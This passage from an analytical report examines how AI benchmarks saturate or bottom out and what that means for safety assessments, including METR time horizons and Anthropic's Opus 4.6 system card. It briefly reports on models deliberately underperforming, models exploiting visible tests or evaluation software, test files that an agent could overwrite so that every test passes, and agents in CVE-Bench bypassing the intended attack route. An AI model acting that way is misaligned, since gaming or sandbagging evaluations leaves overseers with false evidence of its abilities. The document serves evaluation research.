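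Refusals usually count as failures too. Haiku refused some steps in 1.1% to 1.6% of the multi-turn episodes, almost always when the story was set in a laboratory that stored biological samples, even though the task was only to remember a fact. A test of dangerous biology would presumably provoke far more refusals, so a score of zero might show only that the model's safeguards worked.

An agent can also make the right decisions but fail to write out the results correctly. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which agents process records and must decide whether to retry or skip when faults occur. In the most demanding version, they must also write out and submit the full set of cleaned records. The weakest models' scores in that version reflect both bad decisions and failures to copy out the records. A second version separates the two by having the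 harness write the final file.

A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case a better setup would not necessarily reveal what it can do.

How much help an evaluator should give a model depends on the purpose of the test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from its standard harness and from one that preserves reasoning.

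That rule suits a leaderboard, which should not reward a developer for building special software. It is too strict for an evaluator who wants to show that a model can't do something, because a determined user could build such software. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave coding agents a complete log of the game that they could search with programs, and Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The log raised scores by 18 points over similar coding agents without one. An evaluator who had tested only an agent without the log would have underestimated what a user could get from the model.

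### Broken tasks and wrong answers

Better software can't raise the score on a task that nobody can pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, no longer worked. The tasks relied on live websites whose addresses, layouts or functions had changed since the benchmark was created. The grader looked for parts of pages that had disappeared, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

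Wrong answer keys are harder to spot, particularly when few people can answer the questions. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

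In response, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports lower rates of expert disagreement, 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate was 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to make a question disputed, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% depends on how disagreement is counted. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error, since an expert can dispute a correct answer or overlook a wrong one. Phan, Gatti and colleagues also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that they can keep correcting.

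A later review of all 2,500 questions suggests that the problem went well beyond chemistry and biology. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not every revision means that the answer was wrong, because some error categories concern only the worked explanation. After the revisions, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they made up roughly a quarter of the set.

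The gain may be somewhat inflated. Zhai and colleagues used leading models to help find faults and propose repairs, which could have moved some answers closer to those models' own. Experts made the final decisions, but they had seen the models' suggestions.

Even so, the faults in Humanity's Last Exam explain little of the early models' low scores. If a quarter of the answer keys are wrong, a model that can solve 4% of the questions will still score about 3%.

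### Keeping the questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models failed. This filter makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. It will fail 190 sound questions and, unless it happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, all 50 faulty ones. Keeping only the failures leaves 240 questions, 21% of them faulty, up from 5%.

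Selection also pushes down the scores of the models used for it. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of 500 questions and no chance on another 500. The evaluator gives it one attempt at each question and keeps those it fails:

| Group of questions | Candidates | Kept after one attempt | Expected passes on a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance each | 500 | 300 | 120 |
| No chance | 500 | 500 | 0 |
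| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 120 |

The model scored zero on the 800 remaining questions because only questions it failed were kept. On a fresh attempt, the same model would get about 120 of them right, or 15%. If a new model then scores 25%, the apparent gain is 25 percentage points, but the real gain is only 10.

The remedy is to discard the attempts used for selection and run the old model again on the finished benchmark, preferably several times. When Phan and colleagues tested the models they had used to filter questions, scores ranged from 2.7% to 8.0%. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

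Fresh attempts correct for bad luck, but not for differences in which questions models can answer. Suppose two models can each answer 200 of 1,000 questions, and 40 of those are the same. If an evaluator keeps only the 800 questions that the first model fails, that model will score zero however many times it is run. The second model will get 160 right and score 20%, although the two did equally well on the original set. To compare them fairly, the evaluator would need to go back to all 1,000 questions. An easier option is to compare only models that weren't used to select the questions.

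### False passes

A false pass occurs when the grader accepts an attempt that did not properly do the task. If p is the true success rate and f is the share of failed attempts that the grader wrongly accepts, the measured rate is:

measured rate = p + (1 − p)f

The table shows what happens when f is 1%.

| True success rate | Measured rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
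| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 8% |

If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a tenfold rise in the true success rate, from 0.1% to 1%, appears as a rise from 1.1% to 2.0%. With 1,000 attempts before and after the improvement, the evaluator would expect about 11 passes and then 20, a difference of only 1.6 standard errors. With a perfect grader, the expected counts would be 1 and 10, a difference of 2.7 standard errors.

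An evaluator who knows f can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f)

But f has to be known very precisely. If the measured rate is 1.1%, the true rate is about 0.2% when f is 0.9%, and zero when f is 1.1%. Checking every pass by hand is more reliable and usually takes little work, because at that measured rate 1,000 attempts would produce only 11 passes.

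False passes are even more misleading if they become more common as models improve. Suppose a new model still succeeds 0.1% of the time, but the grader wrongly passes 2% of its failures instead of 1%. The measured success rate rises from 1.1% to 2.1%, almost the same increase that a real tenfold improvement would produce.

Some graders are far worse than this. On the Remote Labor Index, at least 65% of the passes that the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 were false. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had faulty tasks and seven had faulty grading.

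Their best-known example is τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test τ²-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse. The grader checked only that the agent had left the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent that also dumped the entire database into its reply could pass another 2% of the tasks, because the grader only searched the reply for certain text.

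Other flaws reward agents for tampering with the tests. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password. It could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible but did not show that any model had done it.

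However, leading models have exploited other tests. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a METR report of models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of doing the intended task. It cautions that these are individual cases under particular conditions, so they don't show how often models cheat.

### How to check a zero

Evaluators should first confirm that success is possible. A person, or a program that follows a reference solution, should complete the task with the tools the agent will have and get a pass from the same grader. This check would have exposed OSWorld's broken browser tasks. But it can't show that the grader accepts every good solution, and some of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted only one solution.

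The evaluator should also run an agent that does nothing, which ought to score zero. If that agent passes some tasks, the evaluator can repair those tasks or report the agent's score as the true floor. τ-bench shows that it is also useful to test an agent that returns everything it can find.

Lencevicius ran a similar pair of checks before the memory experiment. When the harness repeated the needed fact just before the question, both Haiku and gpt-6-luna answered correctly in all 160 episodes. When it withheld the fact, Haiku got none right and gpt-6-luna got 19, about what guessing would produce. The models could therefore do everything the task required except recover a missing fact, which they had no hidden way to find.

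Reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did, can reveal problems that these checks miss. OpenAI found the missing reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 this way. An evaluator should read every pass and a random sample of the failures. The sample has to be fairly large because finding no setup faults in 30 failures only puts the share of such faults below about 10%, by the rule of three.

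Unexpected results are the first place to look for flaws in a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues suggest that constant failure on easy tasks may mean the tasks are impossible, while success only on hard ones may mean the agents have found a shortcut. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, a hacking test, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack that required making a website contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach the server directly, without attacking the website. Closing that route reduced their success rates by 10%.

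Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test with at least one setup that differs in ways likely to affect the score, such as how it handles memory, which tools it offers and how long the agent can work. Two setups that both delete the model's reasoning would both give misleadingly low scores. If the score stays at zero across different setups, the evaluator can report the upper limit on the success rate with more confidence, but only for similar setups.

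Unsolved problems have no reference solution for testing the setup. An evaluator can instead give the model a solved problem of the same kind, with the same tools and grader. If the model passes, the setup is less likely to be the reason it failed the unsolved problem.

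## What happens to safety assessments when the hardest tasks are solved?

A genuine score of zero helps a developer show that a model is safe. If the model can't do a task that is easier than some dangerous activity, it presumably can't do the dangerous activity either. Many developers have used this argument when deciding whether to release a model, because testing the activity itself would be illegal, harmful or far too slow. They can no longer use it once models pass the easier tasks.

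### Arguing from failure

Suppose a developer worries that a model could run a month-long AI research project without human help. Instead of waiting a month, evaluators give it research tasks that take a person one day, and reason as follows:

1. A model that could run the project could also do most of the one-day tasks.
2. This model fails most of the one-day tasks.
3. Therefore it could not run the project.

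The first step requires tasks that are easier for the model, and these are not necessarily the ones people finish faster. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer, so failures on its short projects would be weak evidence about long ones. The second step requires real failures rather than ones caused by a bad setup or a faulty task.

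If the model passes the one-day tasks, the second step is false and the argument proves nothing. Passing them doesn't show that the model could run the project, because a month of research also involves choosing what to study and noticing that last week's result was wrong, and the one-day tasks may test neither.

A pass should be more worrying when fewer harmless models would also pass. Suppose the developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 98% of the time.

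| Chance that a harmless model passes | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 52% |
| 95% | 4% | 10% |

In the first row, the developer learns a lot from either result. In the second, the test is saturated. Nearly every model passes, so a pass leaves the developer's initial 10% estimate unchanged.

### Why an upper bound needs failures

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, is the best-known measurement for this kind of argument. A note from METR in March 2026 gives the formula:

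p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the agent's success rate on a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success equal (h/t)^β. METR finds the h and β that make each agent's recorded passes and failures most probable.

Suppose β is 1 and the five longest tasks in a suite each take a person 16 hours. The table shows the probability of two results for agents with different horizons.

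| Time horizon | Success rate on a 16-hour task | Chance of passing all five | Chance of failing at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20% | 0.03% | 99% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 3% | 81% |
| 64 hours | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| 256 hours | 94% | 74% | 3% |
| 1,024 hours | 98% | 93% | 0.2% |

An evaluator who sees two failures can be fairly confident that the horizon is below 256 hours. If the agent passes all five, the evaluator can rule out a horizon of 16 hours or less but can't set an upper limit, because the longer the horizon, the more probable that result is. A horizon of ten years would fit it better than one of ten days.

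Even a firm upper bound on the horizon would not apply to every task of a given length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous activity of the same length could be one that the agent always completes.

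### METR runs short of long tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR used estimated times for the other 26.

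The extra tasks helped at first, lowering the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR warned that there were still relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

The tasks left little room to measure the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

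| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Estimate divided by lower end | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

Both models were tested on the same suite. The lower end of the interval remained about as informative as before, but the upper end rose greatly because Opus 4.6 failed too few long tasks to limit it. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally and described the benchmark as nearly saturated.

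The upper end of the range is what matters for a safety argument. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards before any model reaches a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The developer had less than five months if Opus 4.6's horizon was really 66 hours, but almost 18 months if it was 5.3 hours.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

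### How analysis choices move the estimate

When an agent fails many long tasks, those failures fix the point where its curve crosses 50%. When it fails few, the answer depends more on the analyst's assumptions. In the March note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon under several alternatives, each of which a reasonable analyst might have chosen or used as a check:

| Analysis | Horizon for Opus 4.6 |
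|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 h |
| Use the same slope, β, for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for errors and leave out public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is the strangest because turning failures into passes made the model look weaker. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make a steep curve fit badly. The fitting procedure therefore flattens the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Failures on much longer tasks would normally pull the curve back down, but the suite has no task over 30 hours.

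The effect is larger for tasks longer than any in the suite. METR's figures imply that the flatter curve gives Opus 4.6 about an 18% chance of completing a 160-hour task, while the steeper one gives it 6% or 7%. Careless mistakes on tasks lasting a few minutes therefore more than double the model's predicted success on tasks lasting a month. METR had no tasks of that length to check either prediction.

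The public tasks mattered because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few of them. It passed every attempt at one task, training a small chatbot, that its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this type of problem. A handful of tasks could still move the estimate by 40%.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of its estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true value, so a task listed at 16 hours could take a person four hours or 64. Such errors tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length. To correct for this, METR added random errors to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no errors.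 It stresses that the result is rough, and that the true correction could be anything from nothing to a 60% reduction.

METR correctly points out that such changes generally leave the estimate within the published interval, but the last row of the table is only just inside it. The interval was already so wide that staying inside it is a weak test.

Other corrections raise the estimated horizons instead. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then appear harder for people. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the published figure errs on the safe side by overstating what a model can do.

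The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by at most 10%, while a systematic error in human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task length were 2.3 times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. However, METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate as well. A forecaster estimating how fast AI is improving can tolerate an error that scales every horizon equally, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold needs an accurate horizon.

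### Does ten times longer mean ten times harder?

METR's formula also assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaced the straight line with a curve that could rise faster at some task lengths than at others, and let each task's difficulty differ from what its length would predict.

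Difficulty barely changed with task length between two and 30 minutes and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested the curves on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting, and theirs predicted better than METR's.

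The reanalysis changes little for current safety decisions, because the flat stretch mainly affected models from the GPT-4 era, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. It matters more for future decisions, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than a day. Only month-long tasks can show whether the curve is flat or steep between one week and one month. If it is flat, a model that masters week-long tasks may soon manage month-long ones as well, but if it is steep, the model may still be far from doing so.

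### Longer tasks in November 2026

On 20 November, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends with the warning that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

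The longer tasks let METR follow the trend further. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest tasks models could complete at the end of 2026 would take a person 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that they would take more than about 40, so progress has been near the top of that range.

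A doubling time of 3.6 months may not mean that the pace has changed. With the January suite, METR had found doubling times of 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. The new figure lies between the two, and all three depend on which models and tasks METR included.

Evaluators can set an upper bound on models' abilities only if models fail some tasks, and the open-ended tasks again produced some failures. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models judged the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at work that a computer can check automatically, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

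These failures suggest only that current models can't replace a researcher who decides what is worth investigating. A model without good judgement can still speed up research if a person supplies the judgement and the model does the rest. Evaluators therefore can't rule out rapid AI-driven progress just by showing that a model can't do the whole job alone.

Timing people on longer tasks is also slow. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR typically had about four people attempt each task. If four people each spent 40 hours on a task, 30 such week-long tasks would take 4,800 hours of skilled work. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a suite's longest tasks are four times the best model's current horizon, newer models will reach the end of the suite in about seven months.

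### Decisions without an upper bound

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had already mastered most of the company's automated tests of AI research. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that those tests could no longer rule out the level of ability that would call for stricter safeguards. To decide whether the model had reached that level, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

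The survey covered things that automated tests miss, because the staff had seen the model do real, often untidy work. But only 16 people answered, and even if they were a random sample of staff, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they had probably all seen it succeed and fail at similar things, so they could all have been wrong in the same way. An automated test applies the same standard to each new model, whereas employees' idea of an entry-level researcher may change as they get used to better tools.

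Anthropic described its cybersecurity tests as saturated at the same time. Given 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions. But with one attempt at each task, it solved only 66% of CyberGym, in which models reproduce known flaws in real software.

This use of the word is looser than Akhtar and colleagues' definition, but it makes sense for a safety argument. A model that solves two thirds of the tasks can already be a capable attacker. Attackers can also retry, and a model with a 14% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. A cyber test can therefore still be useful for ranking models long after it has stopped being useful for ruling out danger.

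Solving the tests didn't prove that the model could carry out a serious attack, because competition problems are built to have a solution and no defender is watching the network to shut the intruder out. After February, however, a developer who wanted to claim that such a model couldn't carry out such an attack needed evidence from harder targets. Without it, the developer had to assume the model might be capable and argue that its safeguards would prevent misuse.

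### Evidence from real work

Evaluators can also look at how models perform in actual jobs, which usually still leave plenty of room to fail. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of them lead its index of general capabilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers "No", based on early results from InnovationEval, a test of AI research.

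Records from inside AI companies show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's and Google's internal work with the length predicted from their benchmark scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. They come from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from METR, so some of the gap may be due to the conversion. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and in January one of the time horizon method's main developers complained in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the method's precision.

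If Naam is right, a 40-hour horizon could correspond to little more than an hour of real research at the same success rate. That is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof of danger, but it does little to show that a model is safe. Employees use models for whatever is convenient and give up when something else would be quicker, so records of ordinary use show what models typically do, while a safety argument has to cover what a model could do for someone determined to get the most out of it.

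Experiments on real work can avoid a ceiling by measuring speed instead of counting passes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A program can nearly always be made a little faster, so this measure doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a list of tasks does.

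The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and it compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or whether people would save as much time on research that is harder to measure. With more tasks and a group working without AI, the same method could estimate how much models accelerate research, which tests of models working alone can't do.

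### Outside assessors

A developer can also let independent experts examine evidence that it will not publish. METR examined such evidence at Anthropic in October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

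This kind of conclusion differs from an upper bound on ability. METR was estimating something that had already started to happen, and the estimate could be informative even if the model failed nothing. The estimate still depended partly on benchmarks, because part of the evidence was faster progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can become less precise as the tests that feed into it saturate.

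More seriously, outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The assessors could state their overall conclusions freely and list which kinds of evidence were missing. They also acknowledge that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anyone can recalculate Opus 4.6's time horizon from METR's public data and find that it might be seven hours instead of 12, but readers have to take the October assessment's range of 1.3 to three largely on trust.

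## How can a set of tasks avoid both ends of the scale?

If a developer whose tests are all saturated replaces them with tasks that no model can do, scores will bunch at zero instead of 100%. To avoid both extremes, evaluators can change which tasks a model attempts or how they score its performance. Every remedy has a drawback, and several work at only one end of the scale.

### Give hard tasks their own score

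The easiest remedy is to mix easy and hard tasks and report scores separately for each difficulty band. If a benchmark has 100 tasks in each of three bands and a new model improves only on the hard ones, the score for the hard band will rise three times as much as the overall score.

| Band | Old model passes | New model passes | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97 | 97 | 0 |
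| Medium | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| All 300 tasks | 158 (52.7%) | 167 (55.7%) | 1.1 |

The same nine extra passes are convincing evidence of improvement in the hard band, but too few to stand out from chance variation in the overall score. Most of that variation comes from the medium tasks, because their outcomes are the least predictable.

If an evaluator checks five difficulty bands, there is a 23% chance that at least one result will look statistically significant by luck at the usual 5% threshold, so it is best to decide beforehand which band matters. Human working time is a poor guide to a task's band, since agents on the Remote Labor Index did no worse on longer projects. Models' own results are a better guide, but the bands must then stay fixed. If the evaluator keeps moving newly solved tasks out of the hard band, that band's score will never rise.

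Using one kind of task in many sizes can help. On Epoch AI's podcast, the research engineer Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can read the documentation and run the original program. The programs range from trivial utilities to ones of about 100,000 lines, and in principle the same setup could extend to tens of millions. But models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released, so a benchmark with a wide range of task sizes can still turn out to be mostly easy.

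### Choose tasks to suit the model

A fixed mixture wastes attempts, because a strong model gains nothing from the easy tasks and a weak one gains nothing from the hard ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose each task according to how the model did on the previous ones, as some school examinations do. They first estimate every task's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 earlier models. Then they repeat a loop:

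1. Estimate the new model's ability from its results so far.
2. Find the unused task with the most item information at that ability.
3. Run the model on that task and return to step 1.

For example, the loop could choose from four tasks with difficulties of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1, and assume beforehand that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It starts with the task at 0. If the model passes, its estimated ability rises to 0.40, and the closest remaining task is the one at 0.5. If the model passes that too, the estimate rises to 0.76, so the task at 1 comes next. If the model fails that one, the estimate falls to 0.50.

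Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, using saved copies of six models from different stages of their training. In one test, they checked whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures the same ability. The table shows how many places off the predicted ranks were, on average.

| Tasks per benchmark | Random tasks, percentage score | Random tasks, ability estimate | Chosen tasks, ability estimate |
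|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 500 tasks, choosing them carefully hardly improved the ranking, but it roughly halved the fluctuation in scores between one saved copy and the next. It also delayed saturation. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level while its estimated ability kept rising. The method also avoided faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones, and a chosen set contained 0.01.

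Tasks also differ in how many tokens they use. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* divides each question's information by the number of tokens it is expected to use. With this method, predicting a model's scores on 112 unseen sets of questions to within about seven percentage points took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. The main analysis left out reasoning models, whose token use varies far more.

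A selection rule can only choose from the tasks in the collection. If the hardest task has a difficulty of 3 and the model's ability is 6, the best available task gives 0.045 units of information, less than a fifth of what a well-matched task would give. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the tasks none of the 102 earlier models solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty, so a stronger model quickly reaches them and the method has no basis for choosing among them. The method also needs results from earlier models. These are plentiful for multiple-choice questions, but nobody has run 102 models on a set of week-long projects.

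### Join benchmarks on one scale

An evaluator can combine several narrow tests instead of building one with a wide enough range. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues started with about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced the recorded scores.

The method depends on models that have taken more than one benchmark. In this example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

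| Model | Score on benchmark 1 | Score on benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | not tested |
| Beech | 88% | 12% |
| Cherry | not tested | 50% |

A score of 88% has log-odds of about 2, so Beech's capability is two units above the difficulty of benchmark 1. It is also two units below the difficulty of benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 is four units harder than benchmark 1. Alder's capability equals the difficulty of benchmark 1, and Cherry's equals the difficulty of benchmark 2, so Cherry is four units more capable than Alder, although they have no test in common.

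Without Beech, that gap could be any size, because adding ten units to both Cherry's ability and the difficulty of benchmark 2 would leave every predicted score unchanged. Beech is a weak link if it scores 99% on one benchmark and 1% on the other, since a few lucky or unlucky answers would then change the estimated gap a lot. The best links are models that do moderately well on both benchmarks, which is only possible if the benchmarks are not too far apart in difficulty.

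Anthropic built its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, scores from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with those of the public index because too little data connects the two.

Scores at the ceiling are also a poor basis for linking benchmarks. A score of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so an analyst working on that scale has to replace it with something lower. Choosing 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this kind of choice affects the current index. Faulty answer keys are another problem, because an analyst who fits a curve that runs up to 100% would mistake the faults for a limit on the models' ability. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain mistakes, according to Understanding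 AI.

A scale can put models in the right order and still get the distances between them wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar scale to adjust AI prices for quality, and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks that models might have seen in training barely changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.998, but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year. A stable ranking is therefore little reassurance to forecasters who plot progress over time, because they need the distances to be right as well.

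The index is still the best of these tools for following progress over several years, because it stays useful longer than any single benchmark. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But combining benchmarks doesn't add harder tasks. In the earlier data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends nearly twice as far upwards as downwards. METR's time horizons had the same lopsided uncertainty, and in both cases, fixing it for the strongest models requires tasks they fail.

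### Scores without a fixed top

A pass mark hides the differences between results that meet it. If the task is to make a program run in under 20 seconds, an agent that gets it down to 19 seconds and one that gets it down to two both pass. Scoring the running time itself distinguishes them.

Epoch AI recommends several benchmarks of this kind. AlgoTune measures how much models can speed up numerical programs, ALE-bench measures how well they write programs that solve problems with many constraints, and PostTrainBench measures how well they improve other AI models through further training. A person's result can be a reference point on such a scale, and models can still score above it.

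One very large speed-up can dominate the average of these scores. If an agent leaves three programs unchanged and makes a fourth run 100 times faster, the ordinary average is a 26-fold speed-up. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root, is 3.2 and is much less sensitive to a single extreme result. Neither average measures ability directly, because the first doubling of speed may come from removing an obvious mistake and the next may require a new algorithm. Many problems also have a hidden limit on speed. For example, a program can't finish before it has read its input, so scores will bunch together as programs approach that limit.

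Open-ended scores don't prevent floor effects either. An agent that can't improve the program at all gets the same score whether it nearly succeeded or had no idea where to begin.

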